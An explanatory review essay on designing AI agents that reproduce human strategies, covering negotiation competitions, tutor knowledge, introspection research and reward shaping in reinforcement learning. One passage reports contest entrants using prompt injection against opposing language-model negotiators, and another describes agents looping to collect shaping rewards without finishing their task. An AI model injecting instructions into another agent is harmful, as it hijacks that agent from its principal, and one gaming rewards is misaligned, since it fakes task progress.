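Even this claim is weaker than it looks. A third program, which played a board game in three roles, brings the total to 11 comparisons, and the students' agents predicted the right direction in ten. But the researchers' programs did better than ordinary human negotiators in nine of the 11, so a developer who assumed that her program would always win would have been right nine times, only one fewer than the students' agents.

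The students' agents were more useful for comparing the two programs. KBAgent did better than QOAgent against people in all four roles, and against the students' agents in three. Lin and colleagues recommend testing extensively against such agents before a trial with people. That seems reasonable, because a developer can run them as often as she likes, and a mistaken result does little harm if she still tests the final version on people.

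### Less help for the player in need

In the board game, Colored Trails, each player has to reach a goal square and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square she enters. Players can trade chips, but they don't have to keep their promises. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each chip she has left, and loses 15 for each square she is short of the goal.

Lin and colleagues cite a 2004 study of the game by Grosz and colleagues. People in that study were more helpful to each other than the agents they designed were, and scored higher as a result.

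Lin and colleagues' scores fit this finding. In one version of the game, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed chips from her. The player who needed help averaged 97.26 when two people played, but only 45.25 when two students' agents played. The other player scored about the same either way (181.45 with people and 178.38 with agents), so people's better results for the player who needed help did not lower her partner's score. Scores alone can't show whether the agents were less generous or just less skilled at arranging trades. In either case, a study that used these agents to test whether people cooperate without binding agreements would underestimate how much they do.

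One reason may be that a student who writes an agent to score well has to decide in advance whether giving away chips will improve its score, when no one is asking her for help. The comparison of stated and live choices found that punishment was also more common in live play.

### Negotiators written in plain language

People can now make a negotiating agent without writing code, by giving a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. This solves the problem that Mash and colleagues had with vague descriptions, because a language model can act on an instruction to stop when the total is "close" to 21. But a prompt is rarely a complete strategy, so the agent's behavior also depends on how the model interprets words like "close" and fills in what the prompt leaves out.

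Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition for such agents. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for negotiations they hadn't seen, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests).

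Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. When they did reach a deal, though, they earned fewer points than cold agents in the rental and job negotiations, and dominant agents got more for themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as evidence that principles of human negotiation carry over to agents, and it does suggest that these agents respond to warmth somewhat as people do. It doesn't show that the agents resembled the people who wrote their prompts, because the ratings describe only the prompts. A hard bargainer who thought warmth would win may have written a warm prompt.

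Some entrants also used tactics that would make no sense between people. One was prompt injection, or writing messages that the other side's language model will treat as instructions. An agent that does this may serve its author well, but its behavior doesn't show how she would negotiate herself.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra looked more closely at the people who write agents' prompts. Participants wrote one prompt for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off and divided the $4,000 difference between them. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. In other negotiations, people bargained with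 each other under the same rules.

The agents' results varied at least as much as results between people did, even though everyone had the same goal and information. The results depended systematically on who had written the prompt. Imas and colleagues found that the prompt writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no access to those characteristics. A numerical representation of the prompts' wording explained 63%.

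So the agents did take on something from the people who wrote them, but not necessarily the way those people bargain. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, the effects of gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those in negotiations between people. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, gives an example. Women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's agents got better results than men's. If that is right, a researcher who used the agents to study the gap between men and women would reach the wrong conclusion about which group does better. According to the same summary, about 35% of deals between people split the money equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents.

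The agents' performance depended partly on how well each person could write a prompt. Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency", and it varied considerably from person to person. An agent may do badly because its author bargains badly or because she writes unclear instructions, and a researcher can't tell which from the agent's results alone.

The task also discouraged the rules that would have been easiest to check. Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* list strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, as the mark of a bad prompt, and a rich set of instructions as the mark of a good one. Following this advice may help an agent win, but a page of general instructions leaves far more to the model than a limit like Ann's, which specifies exactly what she would do at any price.

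The choice of model may matter too. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference in their experiment, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats the company that supplies the model as a source of variation, alongside the person and the prompt. Anyone who has checked a set of prompts against human behaviour with one company's model would be wise to recheck them with another company's model before switching to it.

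Another way to deal with differences in writing skill is to have the language model write the prompt. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The company based each agent's prompt on the answers and promised the employees that they would exchange the goods their agents agreed on. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, but the model still has to guess what a person would do in any situation the interview didn't cover.

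## Experts' accounts of their own method

Experts have methods that an agent could follow, but practice can make those methods harder to describe. A tutor who has corrected thousands of wrong answers has a method that works, and she has probably had to explain it to colleagues, but she no longer thinks about each step. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was recognising a familiar face without being able to say how. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. If much of a tutor's skill is tacit, an agent that follows her description will leave out part of what she does.

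### Two accounts of how tutors correct mistakes

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how expert maths tutors respond to a pupil's mistake. One came from interviews with tutors, and the other from a language model given the replies expert teachers suggested for such mistakes.

Both accounts go back to 2024 work by Wang and colleagues. They collected 700 excerpts from real tutoring sessions with young children, each ending with a mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and asked expert teachers what they would have written instead. In one excerpt, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says he has ten left. The novice told the pupil it was a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

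Wang and colleagues also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a framework with three steps. The tutor works out what type of error the pupil has made (a guess, say, or a careless slip), picks a strategy from a list of ten, and then identifies the intention behind it from another list of ten. The interviewers, not the tutors, wrote the framework and may have lost some of what the tutors told them, but Cho and colleagues treat it as the best that experts could do to explain themselves.

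For the other account, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts, each with the novice's and the expert's reply, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to set out the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It listed about eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, explaining the concept, asking questions and ending with praise. They also had GPT-4o write one account without seeing any excerpts, and another from the excerpts but limited to three steps.

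The researchers tested the accounts in two ways. First, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes with one of the accounts in its prompt, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes, and most of these people read one of the accounts first. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring only, and the researchers calculated how far these replies fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

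| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, no excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account, from excerpts | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's account, from excerpts, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The account from the excerpts beat the interview framework by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, because the experts' behaviour was a better source than their explanations.

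The advantage may have more to do with warmth, though. The novices who read that account scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those who read the framework, but the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. In the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies began with something like "Great job". The framework includes encouragement too, but only as one option in a long list. The tutors may have known that praise matters and told the interviewers so.

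Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of tips for teachers of any subject, one of them from a college's training page for tutors. Its overall scores with the tips were not significantly different from its scores with the account from the excerpts. The account did score higher than the tips for usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which is the best evidence that GPT-4o had found something specific to teaching maths. But the interview framework scored only 0.17 points lower than the account on usefulness, so the interviews had probably captured much of the same knowledge.

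GPT-4o's scores for usefulness, which matter most for learning, are less reliable than its scores for caring. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. No pupil saw the replies, so nobody knows which would have taught the most. Newer models from Anthropic gave broadly similar results, but with the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview framework worked better than the model's own accounts.

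A more basic problem for anyone who wants a stand-in for these tutors is that the scores measure how good a reply is, not how closely it resembles what the expert would have said. GPT-4o scored 0.68 points higher than the experts when given the account from the excerpts, and about the same as they did with no guidance. Matching their score is little evidence that it replied as they would. To test resemblance, the researchers would have to check whether, for example, GPT-4o suggested a drawing or gave a hint where the expert did the same.

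Neither account is a strategy in the strict sense, either. The framework lists ten things a tutor might do but not when to do each one, and the eight steps are much the same for every mistake. An agent that follows one of these accounts has to rely on the language model to decide what to do in each case.

### Why people misdescribe what they do

Polanyi's tutor knows that she can't explain her method, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give confident explanations that are wrong. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible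 theory of what would cause it, much as an onlooker would.

If they are right, a designer who asks an expert for her strategy may get a sensible one that the expert doesn't use. This is worse than a vague answer because the designer has no reason to doubt it.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that it depends on when and how the question comes. People can usually report what they are attending to at the moment. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say each intermediate number as she reaches it, but if an experimenter asks her about it an hour later, she has to reconstruct what she probably did. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended that people think aloud during a task, and that experimenters not ask them to justify what they are doing, since having to give reasons can change how a person does the task. (Programming an agent demands a great deal of explanation,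 so it's not surprising that it changed how students played the game with the vanishing doors.)

Thinking aloud captures only what a person attends to, as Ericsson and Simon accepted. It probably wouldn't have revealed the effect of position on the shoppers' choice of stockings, because they were never thinking about position. It may also miss steps an expert has practised until they are automatic, which are the ones a designer would most like to have.

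### How well people know their own priorities

More recent evidence suggests that the pessimistic view is too general. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose 100 times between two rental homes described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices.

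In the textbook model of such a choice, a home with attributes x₁ to x₉ has the value

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each w is the weight on one attribute, and the person picks the home with the higher value. But people often take shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they care about most. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full sum, whereas only about 40% of their own participants did. A researcher who fits the wrong formula will get the wrong weights, and an accurate self-report will then look like a mistake.

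Across the nine attributes, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict this figure, and the average guess was 0.44. About half the participants in these studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. In a third study, where people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

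People seem to know more about their own weights than they could work out from remembering their choices. The researchers showed each person's choices to someone else, who earned more for describing the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the people themselves, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. An agent needs to know the shortcuts as well as the weights. Suppose two renters both care most about size, but one adds up all nine attributes while the other looks at size alone. If a slightly smaller home is better in every other way, the first may take it and the second won't.

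The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be. The researchers named the nine attributes for the participants, told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, and asked them about it soon afterwards. A tutor describing her method has to decide herself what the attributes are. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. Similarly, the students who programmed copies of themselves could not predict how close the copies would be.

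### Asking about contrasts

If people are better at judging particular cases than at stating general methods, an interviewer can ask them to compare cases. The psychologist George Kelly developed one such technique, the repertory grid, in the 1950s. The interviewer presents three cases and asks how two are alike and different from the third. A tutor shown three wrong answers might say that two pupils misunderstood the question and the other rushed. The interviewer then asks her to rate the remaining cases on her own distinction between misunderstanding and rushing. More sets of three produce more distinctions, and the ratings fill a grid with cases along one side and distinctions along the other.

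Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, note that this method doesn't impose a questionnaire's fixed categories on people. That matters for tutoring, where nobody has a ready-made list like the nine attributes of a home. But a grid shows only how the tutor sorts cases, so the interviewer would also have to ask what she does in each one to get a strategy.

Li and Zhao propose a related method for improving the written rules that organisations give to AI systems. Their example is a rule that staff should sympathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. The rule fails with a customer who only wants to know the amount of her refund and gets angrier each time she is offered sympathy. The interviewer compares a case where the rule worked with one where it failed, and looks for the one difference that explains the result. Here, the difference is what the customer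 needs. The improved rule is to find out what the customer needs first, and to pass the case to a person if the system can't tell.

The example of the rule failing has to include something that isn't already in the rule. If the expert says only that the rule doesn't apply to customers who aren't upset, she has repeated the rule. The same question would help if Ann, the lamp shopper, had told us only that she buys a lamp when it's cheap. If we asked about a time she walked away from a cheap lamp, she might remember that it was the first shop of the day, or that the shade was cracked. Li and Zhao offer their method as a proposal for others to test, so it is not yet clear how much better the resulting rules would be. The method also depends on people having encountered the exceptions and remembering them.

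### Inferring a strategy from recorded behaviour

Designers can also skip the interview and infer the strategy from what people do, as DeepMind did in AlphaGo's first stage. But a neural network that predicts behaviour doesn't give the designer a description of the strategy in words. In *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2023) developed Human-Interpret, an algorithm that describes people's strategies in English.

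They tested it on a game that makes planning visible. The player sees a web of points, each hiding a reward or a penalty, and chooses a path from the centre to the edge. She can click on points to uncover them before setting off, but each click costs 1. Points near the centre are worth between −4 and 4, and those at the edge between −48 and 48, so it makes sense to look at the edge first. The order of her clicks shows what she considered and when she stopped looking.

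Human-Interpret first sorts the sequences of clicks into groups that seem to follow the same strategy. For each group, it searches for a short logical formula that fits most of the clicks, using a vocabulary of more than 14,000 conditions that the researchers supplied, such as "this point is at the edge" or "the player has already found the highest reward". It then turns the formula into a procedure and uses a dictionary to translate the procedure into English. One result amounts to clicking on points at the edge until you find a 48 or have uncovered them all. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times and kept the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs.

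The data came from 180 people. For an earlier study, Jain and other colleagues had spent about 120 days going through the data by hand and identified 79 strategies. With Human-Interpret, the work took about 20 days, including building the vocabulary. A typical result contained five strategies, four of which matched ones found by hand. These four covered 51% of the recorded planning.

That coverage is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from two strategies, searching the edge for a 48 (37%) and not looking at anything before setting off (13%). Another of the four strategies is clicking at random. Skirzyński and colleagues report that the method recovers 40% of the true strategies, but they count only the ten that Human-Interpret found in at least one of their test runs, and four is about 5% of all 79. The descriptions were also less precise than the ones people wrote,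 predicting players' clicks about three times as well as chance, compared with about four times for the hand-written strategies.

The algorithm missed one common strategy entirely because its vocabulary had no term for the second-highest reward. In about 6% of rounds, players stopped after finding that reward twice in a row. Tutors could likewise fail to describe a strategy in an interview if they lack a word for something they respond to.

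Skirzyński and colleagues think the method could work for other kinds of planning, and suggest that chess players could try out moves on a second board while they think. This would leave a record of their planning, but a tutor deciding how to answer a child leaves no such record. When there is a record, a designer could show the player the English description and ask whether it matches what she does. The researchers don't explore this use, but the results of Morris and colleagues suggest that many people could give a useful answer.

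### What descriptions leave out

Some judgements may be hard to describe even with a great deal of data. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's judgement is like this. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields and records of how people had judged them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story.

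They then predicted these judgements with three models. The first used only criteria that a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgements, so it could also pick up patterns that no stated criterion covers. They call its lead over the second model the "articulability gap".

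Stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of what could be predicted in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. The share they did not account for was largest in creative writing and peer review, and tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement. The latter pattern fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group rather than to any one member.

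A gap could mean that Spangher and colleagues missed some criteria, so they estimated the value of the ones they hadn't found. If a new search turns up mostly criteria that earlier searches had found, there are probably few left. Ecologists use similar reasoning to count fish. The researchers still don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. The criteria also came from language models comparing examples, not from editors or reviewers describing their own methods, so the figures don't show how much any real editor could explain.

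Their results suggest that a designer should be careful about adding more written criteria to an agent. When a model emphasized stated criteria more, it lost more of the preference they didn't cover. An agent meant to replace a panel of reviewers may need to learn from the panel's past decisions as well as its guidelines.

### Reasons to withhold a method

The experts in these studies have been willing to explain their methods, but experts may be less willing when their explanations become instructions for an AI agent that could replace them. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer tools for writing "agent skills", packages of instructions and examples that an agent can use for a recurring task.

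In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management work through a simulated problem from their field. One task was to handle a private complaint from an employee who didn't want it on file. A language model wrote a skill based on each participant's finished work, written reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers. Participants could correct the skill, then decided whether to let others in an organisation reuse the material. Some were deciding about reuse by human professionals, and the rest about reuse by AI systems.

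People were less willing to authorise reuse by AI systems than by other professionals. Those sharing with other professionals tended to talk about helping them, while those sharing with AI worried about losing control of their expertise and being replaced. They expected to be more willing to share with AI if they kept control and got credit. The study was small, and nobody's job was at stake. Workers with more to lose might share less, or feel unable to refuse an employer.

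Among those who authorised AI reuse, fewer released their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning, partly because conversations can contain sensitive information. This is a problem for inferring tacit knowledge from behaviour, because GPT-4o wrote its best account of tutoring from conversations between tutors and pupils, together with the replies that experts suggested.

Workers have similar reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes. Li and Zhao warn that people become less candid when an organisation keeps a lasting record of failures with names attached. Their method depends on such failures, because a case where the rule broke down reveals the missing condition. Song and colleagues found that some people wanted credit and others wanted anonymity, so an organisation that collects these cases may need to let each contributor choose.

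## Building human knowledge into a reinforcement learner

An agent that keeps learning may soon lose a human strategy it was given, because reinforcement learners tend to drop any behaviour that earns less reward than another they have found, even if an expert recommended it. Most designers want this, since they use human knowledge to speed up training and are pleased if the agent outperforms its teachers. But anyone who needs a stand-in for people has to check how much of the human strategy remains after training.

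### Advice that training can overrule

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes an agent that takes advice from a person who watches it learn and occasionally writes suggestions in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of course slides on an earlier version, gives examples with IF–THEN rules and REPEAT loops. A person might use a rule to advise a football-playing agent to pass if an opponent is close and a teammate is free.

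The agent uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another to see what happens. After each step, it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

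Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate.

Maclin and Shavlik's agent calculates its estimates with a neural network. Their method turns each piece of advice into extra units in that network. These units change the estimates in the situations the advice covers, and training then adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

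An invented example, simplified to use a single estimate for each action, shows how the agent can come to ignore a rule. Suppose the advice to pass raises the estimate for passing to 0.8, while the estimate for dribbling is 0.5, so the agent passes. Suppose also that passing really earns only 0.3 on average, and each pass moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.3. The estimate falls to 0.75, then to 0.705, and after nine passes it is below 0.5. From then on the agent usually dribbles, although nobody has withdrawn the advice.

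Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased the agent's expected reward. It helped at whatever stage of training they gave it, and further advice could increase the reward again. In 2005, Torrey, Walker and colleagues used advice to transfer what an agent had learned in one task to a related task. They presented the agent's ability to refine or discard the advice as a feature of their method.

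An agent is likely to keep following advice through long training if no other behaviour earns more reward, but in that case it might have found the same behaviour without help. It may also keep following advice in situations it rarely meets, because it has had little practice there. Where it gets enough practice, it is likely to stop following advice that reflects a common human mistake, even though a stand-in for people may need to reproduce that mistake.

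Some designers remove the human influence on a schedule. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways for a person's feedback to affect an agent: through its choice of action, its policy, its rewards or its estimates. In the first, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a)

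where H is positive for the action the person recommends and negative for the others. The weight B starts at 1 and falls by 1/30,000 after each game. After 30,000 games of a small version of Pac-Man, it is zero, and the agent chooses by its own estimates alone.

Yu and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated advisers, partly because a single run with a real person took about an hour and a half. They trained a Q-learner until it played optimally, then had it give wrong advice with a set probability. Such an adviser is a questionable stand-in for a person because its errors are random, while people's mistakes often follow a pattern, like those of the players who kept switching doors to avoid losing an option.

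### What 51 programmers could supply

Researchers who test a new way to give a learner human knowledge usually supply the knowledge themselves. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how well other people could do it. They recruited 48 computer science students and three programmers with reinforcement learning experience. The agents used Q-learning, usually with a table that had one entry for each combination of state and action. An agent has to play a great deal to fill in such a table, so human knowledge could help a lot.

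In one game, a simulated footballer faced a single opponent on an 8 × 8 grid. In Pursuit, two predators chased their prey around a 20 × 20 grid. The third game was a version of Super Mario Bros. The tables would have needed about 41,000 entries for football, 46 million for Pursuit and more than 100 billion for Mario.

The participants supplied their knowledge in different forms. With features, the designer replaces the full description of the game with a few facts she thinks matter, such as the distance to the opponent. The agent then treats all situations with the same features as one. With similarities, she scores how alike any two combinations of situation and action are, from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5, when the agent updates its estimate for one combination, it also changes its estimate for the other by half as much. With a shaped reward, she adds points for behaviour such as moving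 towards the prey.

Sixteen students worked on each game and had 45 minutes for each form. The table shows how many of the 16 wrote an agent that beat an ordinary Q-learner (or, at the end of training, at least matched it):

| | Similarities | Features | Shaped reward | Similarities and shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, average during training | 12 | 3 | – | – |
| Football, at the end | 13 | 0 | – | – |
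| Pursuit, average during training | 14 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| Pursuit, at the end | 12 | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Mario, on either measure | 3 | 6 | 5 | – |

The football students did not write shaped rewards because the researchers had already built one into their agents. For Pursuit, the researchers made the agents in the last column themselves by combining each student's similarities with that student's shaped reward.

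Shaped rewards worked best in Pursuit. During training, agents with a shaped reward needed an average of 44.7 turns to catch the prey, compared with 110.1 for agents with similarities, 131.7 for agents with features and 144.0 for the ordinary learner. Combining similarities with shaped rewards reduced the average to 37.3 turns. But by the end of training, the combined agents needed 28.6 turns and those with only a shaped reward needed 25.5, so the combination sped up learning without improving final performance.

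Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods is consistently better than using one alone, which seems too strong. At the end of Pursuit, the combined agent was best for five of the 16 students, and the agent with only a shaped reward was best for eight. (They also report that the combined agent beat both of its parts for ten students, which is impossible if the shaped-reward agent was best for eight.) The combined agents' performance correlated at 0.96 with that of the shaped-reward agents and at only 0.23 with that of the similarity agents, so it seems to have depended mainly on the student's shaped reward.

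Most of the Mario agents failed. In Pursuit, it was enough to reward a predator for approaching the prey, but a reward for moving right, towards the princess, sends Mario into gaps and enemies. The students said they understood the task, and the researchers blame the time limit. The three experienced programmers each took one game with no time limit, and their agents all beat the ordinary learner. But more time didn't always help. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaped rewards and found the first was the best, and the Mario expert said his got worse the longer he worked on them.

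Features did badly in both of the simpler games, even though the football expert thought they were the closest of the three to how people think. His example was a driver at a junction who looks only at the colour of the traffic light. Features may have done badly because an agent can't learn to use a fact its designer left out. If it knows only how far away its opponent is, it can't tell whether the opponent is in front or behind. Features can therefore limit an agent's behaviour permanently, but an agent that shares a person's view of the game won't necessarily choose the same moves.

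The effect of similarities can disappear. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite proofs that the agent still reaches the optimal strategy if the similarities fade quickly enough during training. Even without fading, most of the benefit came early. In Pursuit, similarities saved 34 turns on average across training, but only three at the end.

The researchers judged all these agents by their results, whereas Chalamish and colleagues had checked whether each student's agent made the same choices as the student. These agents probably wouldn't match their students' choices closely, because they learned most of their moves on their own. The knowledge the students supplied also differed little from one student to another. In Pursuit, 14 of the 16 wrote a shaped reward based on moving towards the prey. The researchers could probably have learned little from such agents about how the students' play differed.

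### Why some shaping leaves no trace

If a designer adds rewards carelessly, the agent may collect them instead of doing its task. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, mentions an agent that rode a bicycle in circles and another whose boat got stuck in a loop, collecting rewards without completing its task. An agent can fall into such a loop if it earns rewards for moving towards its goal and loses none for moving away, because it can approach the goal, turn back and earn the same rewards again.

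Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states she thinks more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding this reward leaves the optimal strategy unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a game of T steps that starts in state s₀ and ends in s_T, discounting each by γ for every step that comes before it:

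[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer gives final states a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every strategy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the best strategy without the extra reward is still the best with it.

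Suppose an agent has to cross a park and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Most people follow a path that takes 12 steps, but a separate way through the bushes takes 8. Let γ = 1, so that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The designer wants the agent to walk where people walk, so she gives every point on the path a potential of 5 and everywhere else, including both gates, a potential of 0. The agent gains 5 when it steps onto the path and loses 5 when it leaves by the far gate. Its total reward is therefore still −12 by the path and −8 through the bushes, so it should go through the bushes whether the path's potential is 5 or 500.

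A potential can still be very useful for training. If the designer sets it to minus the number of steps left to the far gate, the agent gains 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step further away, so it finds out right after each step whether it went in the right direction. The designer has put her knowledge of the park into the agent, which learns faster but still ends up in the bushes.

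The theorem applies to the optimal strategy, which a real agent may not reach before training stops. If the potential drew the agent onto the path early and it has hardly explored the bushes, it may still be using the path at that point. It then looks human, but would switch to the bushes with more training. The agent might also settle on either route if both took eight steps, since both would then be optimal.

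Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task. This is a reason to use potentials when the only goal is faster training. But if the agent should behave like a person even when a different strategy would score better, the reward has to change which strategy is best, so the designer must give up the guarantee.

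### Paying the agent to follow people

The simplest way to change the best strategy is to pay the agent directly for the behaviour. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potentials, which reward an improvement, with direct shaping, which pays the agent at each moment according to how well it is doing. In the park, the designer could pay the agent a bonus b for every step along the path. The path then has a total reward of 12b − 12, while the bushes still have −8. The agent does better on the path if

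12b − 12 > −8, so b > 1/3

A bonus of 0.3 isn't enough, because the path then comes to −8.4. With a bonus of 0.4 it comes to −7.2, and the agent takes the path.

But this calculation works only if the designer knows about the bushes. If the agent finds a hole in the hedge and can cross in four steps, the bonus has to be more than 2/3. In general, to keep the agent from taking a separate route of n steps, the bonus has to be more than 1 − n/12. The designer has to guess how good the best non-human strategy could be before anyone has found it. Professional commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake even after seeing it, which suggests how hard it is to make that guess.

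She can't solve the problem by making the bonus very large, either. If b is more than 1, the bonus for each step on the path exceeds the penalty for taking it, so an agent with no time limit would get the most reward by walking up and down the path forever. Some game-playing programs instead receive a penalty for departing from human play, and the designer has to choose its size too.

Even a bonus of the right size may reproduce a crowd's behavior badly. Suppose 70% of people take the path and 30% go through the bushes. A fully trained agent never takes the path if the bonus is below 1/3 and always takes it if the bonus is above 1/3. The designer could match the crowd by training several agents with different bonuses, but she would already need to know that 70% of people take the path. If the path floods, the bonus doesn't indicate where people would walk instead, and the agent takes the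 remaining route with the highest total reward.

### Orders to a simulated battalion

Setting an agent's priorities would be easier if a person could state them in words. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the German armed forces, tried this in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*. They wanted units in a simulation of ground combat to follow military doctrine. They warn that units trained by reinforcement learning may behave unrealistically if the reward is too simple. For example, an agent that earns points only for destroying enemies may neglect its own losses and its mission.

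ReLeGSim is a turn-based simulation game in which an attacker tries to take an area and a defender tries to hold it, each commanding up to ten companies. A human operator gives the agent a priority in ordinary language, such as attacking as quickly as possible or keeping its own losses low. The agent receives this instruction, a map, and information about the forces on each side. It then commands its companies using a vocabulary of 22 words and symbols, including "attack", "move" and "observe".

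The researchers wrote a separate reward for each priority, and the agent earned that reward when it had that priority. In effect, the agent learns which reward each phrase stands for, not what the phrase means from the words alone. An officer who typed an order outside the training set could not count on the agent to follow it. The researchers began training with a single fixed priority and some extra rewards to help the agent, and later mixed priorities at random. Training took about a week and a billion simulation steps.

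Human knowledge also entered this system in ways that training could not override, unlike Maclin and Shavlik's advice. When the agent issues a command, hand-written rules decide how the company carries it out, and the researchers say these rules require expert knowledge of military operations. A filter also stops the agent from issuing commands that make no sense, such as an order to a destroyed unit. The researchers suggest changing the simulation itself when a limit is absolute, as with an area that no unit may enter. This is safer than a penalty, because the agent might accept the penalty if it gained enough by entering.

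To show that the agent complied, Möbius and colleagues present two maps of the companies' movements, one for each of the priorities above. The same trained agent moved its companies differently in the two cases, so the priority affected its behaviour, but they give no figures for how much faster one attack was or how many losses the other avoided. A graph of win rates shows that an agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than an agent trained with one and later overtook it, but win rates don't measure whether an agent follows orders.

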